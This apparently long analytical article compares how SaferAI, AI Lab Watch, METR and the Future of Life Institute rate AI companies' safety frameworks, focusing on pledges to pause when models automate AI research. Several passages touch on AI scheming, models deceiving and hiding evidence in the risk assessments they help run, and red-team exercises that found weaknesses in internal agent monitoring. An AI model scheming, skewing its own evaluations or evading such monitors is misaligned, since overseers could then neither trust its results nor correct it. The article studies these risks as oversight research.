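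The frameworks do best at explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. Ten of the 12 score at least 50% for this, and six score 75% because they make clear who decides and on what basis. Some are also detailed about security. Amazon's framework has almost three pages on it and names the encryption standards the company uses, so it scores 74% for security measures.

Anthropic receives the only 100% score on any criterion, for committing to test its models at fixed intervals and after set increases in computing power. Frequent testing is especially important for research automation, which could shorten the time between one dangerous capability and the next. Yet seven companies score 10% or less on this criterion, and OpenAI scores 0%.

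Risk tolerance was a weak point in 2024 and still is. Meta scores highest here, with 22%, because it describes the catastrophes it wants to prevent in each area. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons or cyberattacks, but sets no tolerance for losing control of a model. No company states the probability it would accept for a harm of a given size, so outsiders cannot check whether a company has kept a promise to hold risk at an acceptable level.

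Companies also score poorly on looking for risks that nobody has yet listed. Nine score 0% and the other three score 7% or 10%. In its earlier framework, OpenAI set up a team to find new categories of risk and described its own list as almost certainly incomplete. The version SaferAI scored does not include the commitment to look for new categories.

SaferAI places automated AI research under the heading of loss of control. The median score for safeguards against loss of control is 6%, the most worrying result for research automation. Most companies that address these safeguards at all describe research they intend to do. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, refers to "actively researching approaches" for models that reach its highest level of concern about misalignment.

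Stelling and colleagues accept that this vagueness may be honest, because researchers do not yet know which safeguards would work. But it is a serious problem for a pause, because a company that stops over inadequate safeguards cannot know when it may start again if it cannot describe adequate ones.

SaferAI is somewhat encouraged by the combined score of 54%, which is three times the median. Companies could improve a great deal by copying each other, which suggests that low scores are partly a matter of choice. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, but G42's scores raise the combined score only slightly. G42 alone holds the top score on just three criteria, and replacing those scores with the next-best ones would lower the total by about 1.5 points.

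More importantly, copying would help least in risk analysis and evaluation, the area that matters most for a pause, which includes thresholds and the policy on stopping. The best existing practices there add up to only 39%, compared with 75% in governance. Boards, auditors and risk officers are familiar from banking and aviation, and a company can adopt them readily. For risk analysis and evaluation, Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet. If so, even a company that wanted to write an excellent pause pledge would have no good model to copy.

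### Why Google DeepMind scores below Meta

Google DeepMind's ranking is surprising, given that it has published far more safety research than Meta. Campos told TIME that Google DeepMind does some good safety research but makes few solid commitments in its policies. For instance, under its framework, the company "may" update a model's safety analysis if monitoring after release makes this seem necessary. The framework also describes safeguards against misuse that the company "may include".

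Weak governance is the main reason for Google DeepMind's low score. Its framework leaves decisions to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them, although the previous version named three councils. It scores 0% both for assigning responsibility for each risk and for emergency procedures. If Google DeepMind matched Anthropic's governance score and changed nothing else, its overall score would rise from 20% to about 30%.

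The technical parts of the framework are among the best. It is the only one to cover all four areas SaferAI looks for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It also has the highest score, 50%, for explaining why its safeguards are enough for the dangers they address. A company that wrote this document could plausibly also have careful, well-run committees that the document does not mention.

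A Google DeepMind spokesperson objected on similar grounds, telling TIME that the reports from SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". Anthropic, whose score had also fallen, did not immediately respond to TIME's request for comment.

Google DeepMind is right about what the score leaves out, but SaferAI excludes research papers and reports on individual models on purpose. It reasons that a framework formally commits a company to keep doing something, whereas a paper may describe a single experiment. Anthropic, for example, published work in 2022 on open-ended searches for a model's flaws, but SaferAI gives it no credit for them because its framework does not promise such searches. SaferAI also argues that counting every publication would favour large companies, which publish more, and that reports on individual models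 vary too much in depth to compare fairly.

Scoring only the framework can also work in a company's favour, because the company loses no points for failures in how it releases its models. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a public preview and took three weeks to publish a six-page report on it. The lawmakers said the delay broke a promise the company had made at an international summit. Campos told TIME that releasing the model without safety information was an "egregious failure".

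The xAI result shows the problem more clearly. SaferAI gives xAI 75% for reporting its risks to the public, and no company scores higher, because xAI's framework clearly sets out the dangers it covers. Stelling and colleagues themselves point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, despite committing in the framework to share test results.

### What the wording of a framework can show

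A low score is still informative because it reflects what a company has bound itself to do. This matters more now that California requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. A regulator can check a company's conduct against a promise that it "will" stop training under stated conditions, but a company that has written that it "may" stop complies whether or not it stops. Google DeepMind's 20% therefore indicates fairly well how little an outsider could demand of the company, though it reveals little about how much its staff know or care about safety.

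Linking frameworks to the law may also make them worse. If detailed promises can lead to fines, lawyers will advise companies to make fewer of them. SaferAI answers that companies should accept this legal exposure because frameworks are meant to hold them accountable. That is a fair point about what companies owe the public, but they still have an incentive to be vague.

Ratings create the opposite incentive, and Stelling and colleagues worry that a company may write strong commitments mainly for its reputation. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI scored highest. Those five may have something to learn from these companies, or the smaller developers may find ambitious promises easy to publish because their models are less likely to trigger them.

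Loose wording may also be reasonable if a framework is mainly a way for a company to learn how to manage unfamiliar risks, because rigid promises could tie the company to mistaken thresholds. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude that current frameworks suit such experiments better than they suit outside scrutiny. But outside scrutiny is the purpose of a pause pledge, and a company that can revise its threshold as it learns could also revise it just as a model reaches it.

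SaferAI checks whether a framework contains a commitment but doesn't judge whether the commitment is good, so even firm and detailed wording can score higher than it should. A company can promise an outside audit and then hire a weak auditor. Tarn could raise its threshold from 20 research tasks to 38 without changing its score for having a numerical threshold.

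## What did AI Lab Watch and METR's comparisons measure?

SaferAI scores only what a company has written into its framework. Zach Stein-Perlman, who worked alone on AI Lab Watch, also scored what companies had done and decided himself how much each action counted. METR gives no scores and leaves readers to judge the frameworks' wording.

### A scorecard by one person

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in April 2024 with no funding and no organisation behind him. He listed actions that AI companies should take to improve safety, then used public information to judge how fully each company had carried them out. His categories included risk assessment, training, deployment, security and internal governance.

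Readers of the forum where he announced the project disputed much of it. The longest criticism came from someone at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that was co-sponsoring an AI safety bill in California. This critic thought the security scores seemed reversed, because the big technology companies have been protecting valuable data for much longer than Anthropic or OpenAI. The critic was also surprised that Microsoft got 1% for risk assessment after signing voluntary commitments at the White House to assess risks, but objected that Stein-Perlman gave too many points for voluntary commitments, since companies can easily break them.

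Those last two complaints are hard to reconcile, because if promises are easy to make, Microsoft should not have received much credit for signing. Stein-Perlman said he disagreed with some of the critic's facts but found the feedback very helpful.

A similar problem came up with the deployment criteria. Some gave points for safeguards, such as checking customers' identities, that one reader thought unnecessary for current, low-risk models. Stein-Perlman agreed this was a flaw. He suggested also crediting a company that showed it was ready to add the safeguard and named a reasonable threshold for doing so. But a company could then earn points just by saying it would act later, and one participant insisted that security, at least, should count only when a company had demonstrated it.

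A pause pledge is a promise to act later, so anyone who scores one has to decide how much credit the promise alone deserves. Giving Tarn, the invented developer, full marks would imply that it had already shown it would stop, while giving it none would rate it the same as a company that had never considered stopping.

Another reader proposed giving points for a record of making and keeping difficult commitments. The rebuilt scorecard has no category for keeping promises, though Stein-Perlman publishes separate pages on companies' commitments and on what he calls their integrity incidents.

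### The version of May 2025

On 26 May 2025, Stein-Perlman announced a new scorecard to replace the old one. He had redone the content from scratch, as he explained in *I made a new safety scorecard* (2025). It has seven categories, and readers can click on any score to see the criteria and evidence behind it. These were the scores on AI Lab Watch in mid-July 2025:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
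|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
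| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Weighted score** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |

Scheming means a model pretends to share its developer's aims while working around safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman wants companies to prepare for this, especially in models they use internally. Extreme security means protecting a model's weights and code from the most capable state hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. Planning covers what a company would do if dangerous capabilities arrived soon and safety turned out to be hard, but no category is about pausing.

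The top three companies earned most of their points from testing their models and publishing safety research. These two categories account for almost four-fifths of Anthropic's total. Meta got over four-fifths of its 5% score from research alone. Research records have a similar effect on the AI Safety Index's grades for Existential Safety.

Anthropic would still rank first, Google DeepMind second and OpenAI third if all seven categories counted equally, with scores of about 26%, 20% and 15%. But three of the categories (scheming, extreme security and planning) are mainly about preparing for much more capable models. On those three alone, with their relative weights unchanged, Google DeepMind would lead with about 10%, followed by Anthropic with 5% and OpenAI with 1%. The overall ranking could therefore mislead a reader who wants to know which company is best prepared for automated research,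 though none of the three companies did well.

### What the percentages mean

Stein-Perlman writes on the site that he endorses "the words more than the numbers", and that the weights and many of the scores are largely judgement calls. When he announced the new version in a forum thread, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a reader asked why, in that case, there were so many numbers. He replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. One of the site's designers added that the numbers help readers find the interesting parts, usually the categories where companies differ most or where they all do badly.

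Another reader called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. OpenAI's 37% for boosting safety research has no unit, such as correct answers on a test, because it depends on which actions Stein-Perlman listed, how he weighted them and how much credit he gave for partial effort. It can support little beyond the claim that OpenAI did less than Anthropic by his standards.

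The weights are also hard to interpret because they combine two judgements. Stein-Perlman weighted each category by its current importance for safety and by how much his criteria could reveal about it. Planning might have a weight of only 6% because plans matter little, or because outsiders learn little from the plans companies publish. The weights could also change, since they depend on current importance. If he decided that scheming had become more dangerous and raised its weight, a company's total would change even if its behaviour had not.

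Stein-Perlman's approach lets people disagree about specific weights. After the 2024 launch, a reader asked for a way to try other weights, and Stein-Perlman posted a spreadsheet of the scores. Someone who cared more about security could use it to recalculate the ranking. By contrast, readers of the AI Safety Index can reweight only whole domains.

Even an exact ranking would not show whether the top company was safe. An early reader warned that a company could rank first and still pose a risk that reasonable people would call unacceptable. Anthropic ranked first with a score of only 27%, so few readers would have taken the scorecard as an endorsement of the company.

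### Checking the companies' safety claims

A company can earn points on a scorecard for testing its models even if the results don't support its conclusions. Stein-Perlman examined companies' reasoning from their test results on a companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, which he announced along with the new scorecard. On 9 June 2025 he summarised his findings in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results and concluded that their models were not too dangerous, but usually did not explain how the results led to that conclusion.

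OpenAI's tests of o3 for help with biological weapons are a clear case. OpenAI placed o3 just below its High threshold, which a model crosses when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI said the test was close to saturation, the point at which a test can no longer distinguish better models from worse ones. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts.

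Stein-Perlman argues that these results suggest a dangerous capability, or at least do not rule one out. OpenAI may still have been right that o3 was below its threshold, because a model can answer written questions better than a biologist but be little help to a beginner whose cell culture keeps dying. But OpenAI did not make this argument or say what result would have changed its mind, so an outsider could not tell whether o3 had fallen just short of the threshold or OpenAI had moved the threshold.

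Stein-Perlman also found that companies' tests often understate what models can do. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. Two of his examples come from tests of AI research. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 21% on part of RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, but METR had got 51% from the same model. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated the result to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72.

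The number of attempts allowed can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose Tarn's latest model has a 40% chance of completing each of the 40 research tasks on a single try. With one try per task, it will complete about 16, fewer than the 20 that would trigger Tarn's rule. With three independent tries, its chance on each task rises to 78% (1 − 0.6³), so it will complete about 31. Tarn's rule does not specify how many tries the model gets, so the company could avoid a pause by allowing only one.

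In research, an engineer can usually run an agent several times and keep the best result. Anthropic once planned to give models ten tries, reasoning that a model that succeeds a tenth of the time can probably be improved easily. A single try can still be the right choice for work that gives no second chance.

Stein-Perlman said he cherry-picked his examples of poor elicitation because companies publish too little for a systematic study. The gap on RE-Bench may also have causes other than poor elicitation. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, he quotes Anthropic's warning that its scores are not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in infrastructure, and admits that he had not investigated this. His evidence shows that reported scores can be far too low, but not how often this happens.

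One reader of the forum version defended high danger thresholds, arguing that current tests make models look more useful than they are. The tests don't require a model to keep track of a long project or learn as it goes, as real work does, so a company could be justified in discounting a strong result. But the reader could not see why Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside it, as safe.

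When asked in the comments what followed from this, Stein-Perlman said he didn't know. He did not expect test results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or their decisions about training and release. If he is right, a precise threshold offers little protection, because it has little influence on what the company does.

Later events gave some reason for more optimism. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reported that by late August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all accepted that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities. The companies said they relied on filters and security to prevent misuse. This suggests that companies will sometimes concede that a model may be dangerous, at least when they can keep selling it with a filter.

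Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025, so the scorecard covers none of the changes companies made to their pause pledges in 2026.

### METR's editions and the nine elements

METR published the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in August 2024, comparing the three detailed frameworks that existed at the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An update followed in November. The March 2025 edition covered twelve companies. The edition of 9 December 2025 covered the same twelve, several of which had revised their frameworks in the meantime.

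For the December edition, METR sorted the contents of the frameworks into nine elements and listed which companies' frameworks contain each one.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
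| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation of capabilities in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Updating the policy | 12 | None |

In 2024, METR described its elements as common to every framework it studied. Now only three of the nine elements appear in all twelve frameworks, and those three require relatively little of a company. A developer can meet them by adding safeguards, describing some oversight and promising to revise its policy, without saying when it would pause.

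The twelve documents also differ in purpose. Cohere's framework is about harms such as malware, discrimination and insecure code, so its lack of a threshold for catastrophic risk is unsurprising. Counting it as one of twelve frontier safety policies makes the industry look more uniform than it is.

### What readers can learn from the quotations

Under each element, METR quotes the companies' documents, usually with a page number, along with the relevant parts of the EU's Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53. METR chooses which sentences to quote and where to cut them, but readers can check those choices and METR's summaries against the original documents.

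METR's comparison can be useful for showing how companies' definitions differ, as with dangerous biological capability. OpenAI's High threshold is defined by whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind measures added harm against a world without generative AI. Anthropic's and Magic's definitions, as METR quotes them, include no baseline.

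The baseline matters because models improve in steps. If each of ten successive releases is 10% more helpful to a would-be attacker than the one before, the help grows to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰), but a company that compares each model only with its predecessor sees ten small increases. A company that compares each model with a fixed starting point is much more likely to notice that it has crossed a threshold. A percentage score or a tick in a table would not show which baseline a company uses, but a reader can find out in a few minutes by comparing the passages.

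Quotations can also show weak wording behind a positive entry. METR counts xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, but the sentence it quotes describes thresholds, metrics and procedures that xAI "may utilize", which is not a promise to act on them. Microsoft deliberately uses qualitative thresholds for flexibility, while the passage METR quotes from the EU's Code of Practice calls for measurable risk tiers. METR does not say whether Microsoft's thresholds would qualify.

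The tally in METR's table makes the frameworks look much better than the passages do. Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. If METR scored its table, all six would get full marks, whereas SaferAI gave them between 18% and 34%. The results are compatible because METR records whether a framework addresses a subject, while SaferAI also assesses how firmly and fully it does so.

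METR counts OpenAI as having the element on timing and frequency of tests, although SaferAI gave OpenAI 0% for regular testing. METR's element also covers testing before a release, so a company can have it without committing to a regular schedule.

The presence of a clause also does not show what a company does in practice. METR lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the seven companies that intend to draw out their models' full capabilities in testing. Six months earlier, Stein-Perlman had criticised all three companies' tests on this point.

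If Tarn added a sentence to its rule allowing training to continue when a rival was about to overtake it, METR's table would probably still list Tarn as having conditions for halting development. A careful reader of the quotation would see the new exception, and could find out when Tarn added it by comparing two editions, as long as METR kept producing them.

### METR's work since December 2025

METR's *Updates* page lists no further edition of the comparison as of 5 November 2026, so the most recent one still quotes the policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026. METR's index of published policies has since listed version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, but readers have to make the comparison themselves.

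Two METR researchers wrote *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a legal guide for staff at AI companies. It summarises what California and the EU require on matters such as incident reporting, model testing and whistleblower protection. It helps readers work out what the law requires of a company, but it does not replace a comparison of what companies have promised.

Much of METR's work in 2026 has instead focused on individual companies. It reviewed the sections on automated research in two of Anthropic's risk reports, publishing the reviews in May and November. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with someone from Redwood Research, had also found new weaknesses.

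These exercises reveal much more about a company's actual preparation than quotations from its framework can, because someone who tries to defeat a monitoring system learns whether it works, however well the framework describes it. But the exercises covered only two companies, and outsiders can attack an internal system this way only if the company gives them access, whereas anyone can compare the published frameworks of all twelve companies.

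## What did the trackers find about readiness to pause for research automation?

By June 2026, none of the five developers that the Future of Life Institute credits with a published safety framework had settled every part of a pause triggered by research automation. OpenAI's written policy came closest, because it still promised to halt development at its Critical threshold. Anthropic had made its pledge depend on its lead over competitors. Google DeepMind and Meta had removed their explicit promises to stop, and xAI had set no threshold for automated research.

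### The parts of a pause

For a pause to work, a company has to settle several things in advance. Tarn, the invented developer, has a trigger (completing 20 of 40 research tasks) and a measurement (the test it runs every three months). It also needs a decision-maker with the authority to order the stop, an action such as ending the training run, and terms for restarting. Tarn's terms are that the hired hackers fail to break in. Outsiders also need to know whether there is a competitor condition. Tarn has none, so it can't use a rival's progress as a reason to continue.

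If Tarn left one of these parts unspecified, it could keep training without breaking its pledge. For example, if it named no decision-maker, three managers might each assume that another would act on the June result, and none would.

No tracker scores all of these parts. SaferAI bases 3.25% of its total score on whether a company has a policy of pausing when safeguards fall short. METR records whether a framework has conditions for halting, and AI Lab Watch had no category for pausing. The table below draws mainly on the quotations and summaries in the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets, which describe the frameworks as of 3 June 2026.

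| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Automated R&D in key domains" | AI self-improvement, High and Critical | Acceleration or automation of machine learning research | No separate threshold | None |
| Measurement | Partly numerical working definition; risk reports every 3–6 months | Automated tests, then closer study by experts | Early-warning tests, no numerical limits | Basic capability check, then realistic tasks (for loss of control) | Honesty test (for loss of control) |
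| Decision-maker | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership; a board committee can reverse it | An unnamed "governance function" | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Not stated |
| Action | Delay development and deployment "as needed" | Withhold release at High, halt development at Critical | Withhold deployment until approved; no wording on pausing | "Develop with Mitigations" | Shut down the system concerned |
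| Terms of restart | Delay can end if the company loses its lead | Safeguards specified that meet the Critical standard | Remaining risk judged acceptable | None, as there is no stop | A "more targeted response" is ready |
| Competitor condition | Yes | Yes | None documented | None explicit | None documented |

### How much automation is too much?

In METR's December 2025 comparison, only five of the 12 frameworks both set a threshold for automated research, treating it as a danger in its own right, and contain conditions for halting development. They belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Magic, which builds coding models. Amazon's framework has such a threshold but no halting conditions. Those of Meta, G42 and NVIDIA have halting conditions but no threshold of this kind.

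The thresholds also describe very different amounts of automation. METR quotes a version of Anthropic's policy that has since been replaced, under which a model crossed the lower threshold when it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Google DeepMind's automation threshold is much higher, requiring a model that could replace "any team of researchers" working to make Google's AI more capable, at about the same total cost.

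"Any team" in Google DeepMind's threshold could mean at least one team or every team, and a model might be able to do one team's work long before it could do every team's. The threshold also has a cost condition. Suppose a team at Tarn costs $5 million a year, and agents could do the same work in a fraction of the time for $15 million. The model would probably not have crossed the threshold, though a company in a close race might be willing to pay the difference. Microsoft's highest threshold is stricter on cost, because the model has to automate the whole research process for a fraction of the cost of human labour.

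Google DeepMind has another threshold for acceleration, which a model crosses when the company has used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The company can confirm this only after the speed-up has happened. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a similar test, a fivefold speed-up. OpenAI gives the example of producing a new generation of models in four weeks, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. If OpenAI waited three months at that pace before declaring the threshold crossed, it would already have made about 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate.

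OpenAI can also declare the threshold crossed earlier, if it has a "superhuman research-scientist agent". That would leave more time to act, but someone has to recognise such an agent, and the Future of Life Institute's staff found no clear link between OpenAI's thresholds and particular tests. Google DeepMind instead sets alert thresholds slightly below its main ones, to warn that a model may cross the main threshold before the next assessment. This is sensible for a company that tests at intervals, but the warning is less useful if the company has not said what it will stop doing.

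### Measuring models that help with the measuring

Automated research creates a measurement problem that a biology test does not, because AI systems may also help carry out the assessment. In its current policy, Anthropic expects AI systems to become responsible for much of the research behind its risk assessments, and it acknowledges that they may be good at deception and hiding evidence. If Tarn's agents wrote the 40 research tasks, ran them and marked the answers, a score of 17 might mean that the model was below the threshold or that the agents had produced a convenient result.

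According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic has responded by aiming for what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. People could check some of the logs, but the plan still depends heavily on AI. Stricter controls, such as enforcing rules on internal use for everyone, including the chief executive, appear in Anthropic's policy only as recommendations for the whole industry.

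xAI has a more basic gap. The Index's reviewers found that its testing contained no data on AI research at all. Its published limit for loss of control, which METR quotes, is a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass. Even a much stricter limit would reveal nothing about whether the model could run experiments or write training code.

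### Who could order the stop?

At Anthropic, the chief executive makes the final decision, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, must also approve relevant decisions on development and deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether either body could veto these decisions.

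OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can reject its advice, but a committee of the board can reverse that decision. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to overrule the group. That would help if the danger is an impatient executive. However, the board committee already gives OpenAI a clearer check, on paper, than any of the other four companies describe.

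Meta names two decision-makers, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. The framework gives them three options when they review a model: ask for more testing or information, require more safeguards, or approve deployment. It doesn't list outright refusal, though a director could achieve much the same thing by repeatedly demanding better safeguards. Google DeepMind and xAI name no decision-makers, and xAI reserves the right to decide that a model's benefits outweigh the risks found in testing.

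Many of these procedures govern deployment rather than training. California's law also focuses on deployment, requiring developers to describe how they review safeguards before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The EU's Code of Practice also asks signatories to decide explicitly whether to continue development. For research automation, internal use is more urgent than release, because that is how a model speeds up development of the next one. But a company that stopped using a model internally could still keep training its successor by other means.

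### Anthropic: from pausing alone to delaying while ahead

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet its own safety requirements, regardless of what rivals did. Because of the "and/or", Anthropic could arguably have delayed a release while continuing to train, which would have done little about research automation.

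Version 3, from February 2026, is weaker. Anthropic now commits to delay its work on AI where necessary, but only as long as it believes it has "a significant lead". One of the Index's reviewers described this as only "consideration" of a pause. That is a little harsh, because the Future of Life Institute itself quotes a sentence in which Anthropic promises a conditional delay.

Anthropic's reason is that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do. It argues that it could be counterproductive for one developer to adopt strong safeguards regardless of what the others do.

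A simple calculation shows how this could be true. Suppose the danger depends largely on which company automates AI research first. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if Tarn is first and its safeguards work, and 15% if a careless rival is first. Tarn has a 60% chance of being first if it carries on, but only 20% if it pauses.

- Carrying on: 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9%
- Pausing: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 15% = 13%

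On these numbers, Tarn makes the world more dangerous by stopping, but the calculation assumes that its safeguards work in either case. A pause pledge applies when they don't. If continuing without them raises the risk from Tarn's own model to 12%, the first line becomes 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 15%, or 13.2%, and pausing is slightly better. The argument against pausing therefore depends on Tarn remaining clearly safer than its rival even without the protection it had called necessary, which a company in its position would easily believe about itself.

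The calculation treats rivals' behaviour as fixed, and the reviewers' main reply is that if every developer relaxes its standards when others do, the result is a race to the bottom. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic reverse the change. Neither side has much evidence about how competitors would respond to a pause, because nobody has seen a leading developer stop alone for this reason.

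One reviewer goes further and says that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates do not fit this claim very well. OpenAI's clause about competitors dates from April 2025, and METR's comparison of December 2025 already included the version of Google DeepMind's framework without any wording on pausing, so both came before Anthropic's change. Meta removed its promise to stop in April 2026, two months after Anthropic's change, but that alone does not show that Meta was following Anthropic. The reviewer may mean that the retreat damaged confidence in such frameworks generally, which is more plausible and harder to check.

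If other companies copy the new condition, nobody would have to stop in a close race, because two companies cannot both have a significant lead over each other. That is also when companies are likely to be most tempted to skip safeguards. But a company that is well ahead gives up less by pausing than a company in third place, and its pause probably achieves more. If a company will only pause under one condition, a large lead is a reasonable one to choose.

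Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant, and the wording the Future of Life Institute quotes contains no measure of this, such as months or test scores. The institute's staff thought Anthropic had the strongest model when they collected their evidence, but an outsider still could not have worked out whether the promise to delay was in force.

Anthropic may also consider rivals in its risk reports, where it can justify going ahead partly with a "marginal risk" analysis of how much danger it adds to what competitors are already creating. If this analysis plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. This guards against an executive using competitors as an excuse, although the directors would presumably hear the same argument that persuaded the executive.

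In exchange for the weaker pledge, Anthropic now publishes more about its decisions. It promises a risk report every three to six months, and an outside review if a report covers a model above its threshold for automated research and omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. The reviewers must see the omitted information unless the law or Anthropic's legal rights prevent it, and they may recommend ways to reduce the risk. Outsiders are now more likely to find out if Anthropic has gone ahead with a dangerous model, but they still could not make it stop.

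### OpenAI: a halt with an exception

OpenAI's first framework allowed it to deploy only models whose risk was "medium" or below after safeguards. The second version, from April 2025, instead requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of a High model before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

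The Future of Life Institute correctly presents this as a shift from the earlier promise, but it compares an older sentence about release with a newer one about development. Both versions prevent OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model until it has reduced the risk. The more important loss is precision, because "sufficiently" gives OpenAI more discretion than a fixed rating did.

The terms for resuming development are also loosely worded. OpenAI can resume when it has *specified* adequate safeguards, which read literally might require only a plan. Another passage in the framework, which METR quotes, requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. Together, the passages suggest that OpenAI would also have to put the safeguards in place. OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that says so.

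OpenAI's competitor condition applies when another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements if it judges that the change does not increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledges the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The last requirement gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose Tarn's safeguards must block 99% of attacks, and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards block 60%. Tarn could lower its standard to 65% and still be more protective than the rival. The requirement about overall risk is stricter in principle, but once the rival's model is available to everyone, Tarn could argue that its own adds very little danger. The public acknowledgement is probably the most useful of the three, since it lets outsiders see that the standard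 has dropped and ask why.

This condition is narrower than Anthropic's in one respect, because it depends on a rival *releasing* a system. A rival that used a dangerous model only to speed up its own research would not give OpenAI grounds to relax. Outsiders can also see whether a company has released a system, whereas Anthropic's condition depends on Anthropic's private estimate of how far behind its rivals are.

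OpenAI said in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey that outside safety tests were complete only after some period of broad internal use. That might be acceptable for a chatbot, because the public does not yet have it. But if a model automates research, staff would already be using it for the work that creates the risk, so a warning from outside testers might come too late.

### Google DeepMind: from "would" to "may" to nothing

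Google DeepMind's pledge changed in two steps. In the first version of its framework, the company said it "would put on hold further deployment or development". Under version 2.0, a response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". The Future of Life Institute found no such commitment in version 3.0 or in version 3.1, dated April 2026. Its sheets record no explanation from the company for the change.

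The sentence used only the word "may," so outsiders already had little to rely on, and removing it changed less than the previous step did. But the sentence had acknowledged that pausing was a possible response, and an employee arguing for a pause could have cited it.

METR lists version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework among those with conditions for halting both deployment and development, while the Future of Life Institute finds no commitment to pause in it. The trackers differ partly because they were looking for different things. Google DeepMind no longer mentions putting anything on hold, but in a passage that METR quotes, it says that releases and large-scale internal deployments take place only after the appropriate governance function has approved the safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough.

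If approval never came, Google's researchers could not use the model on a large scale. This would be a fairly important kind of pause for research automation, and the Index's reviewers overlook it when they call the commitment "voided". But the passage covers the use of a finished model, so it is much weaker evidence of a commitment to halt *development*, which METR's table also credits Google DeepMind with.

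Google DeepMind recommends that a model that accelerates AI research be protected at the third level of a security scale devised by the research organisation RAND, and one that automates it at the fourth. Higher levels are meant to withstand more capable attackers. If such a model arrived before the security was ready, Google DeepMind would have missed its own target, but its framework would not require it to stop training. This could realistically happen, since in mid-2025 AI Lab Watch scored the company at only 5% for its preparation for extreme security, the best score of any developer.

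### Meta: a wider threshold and no stop

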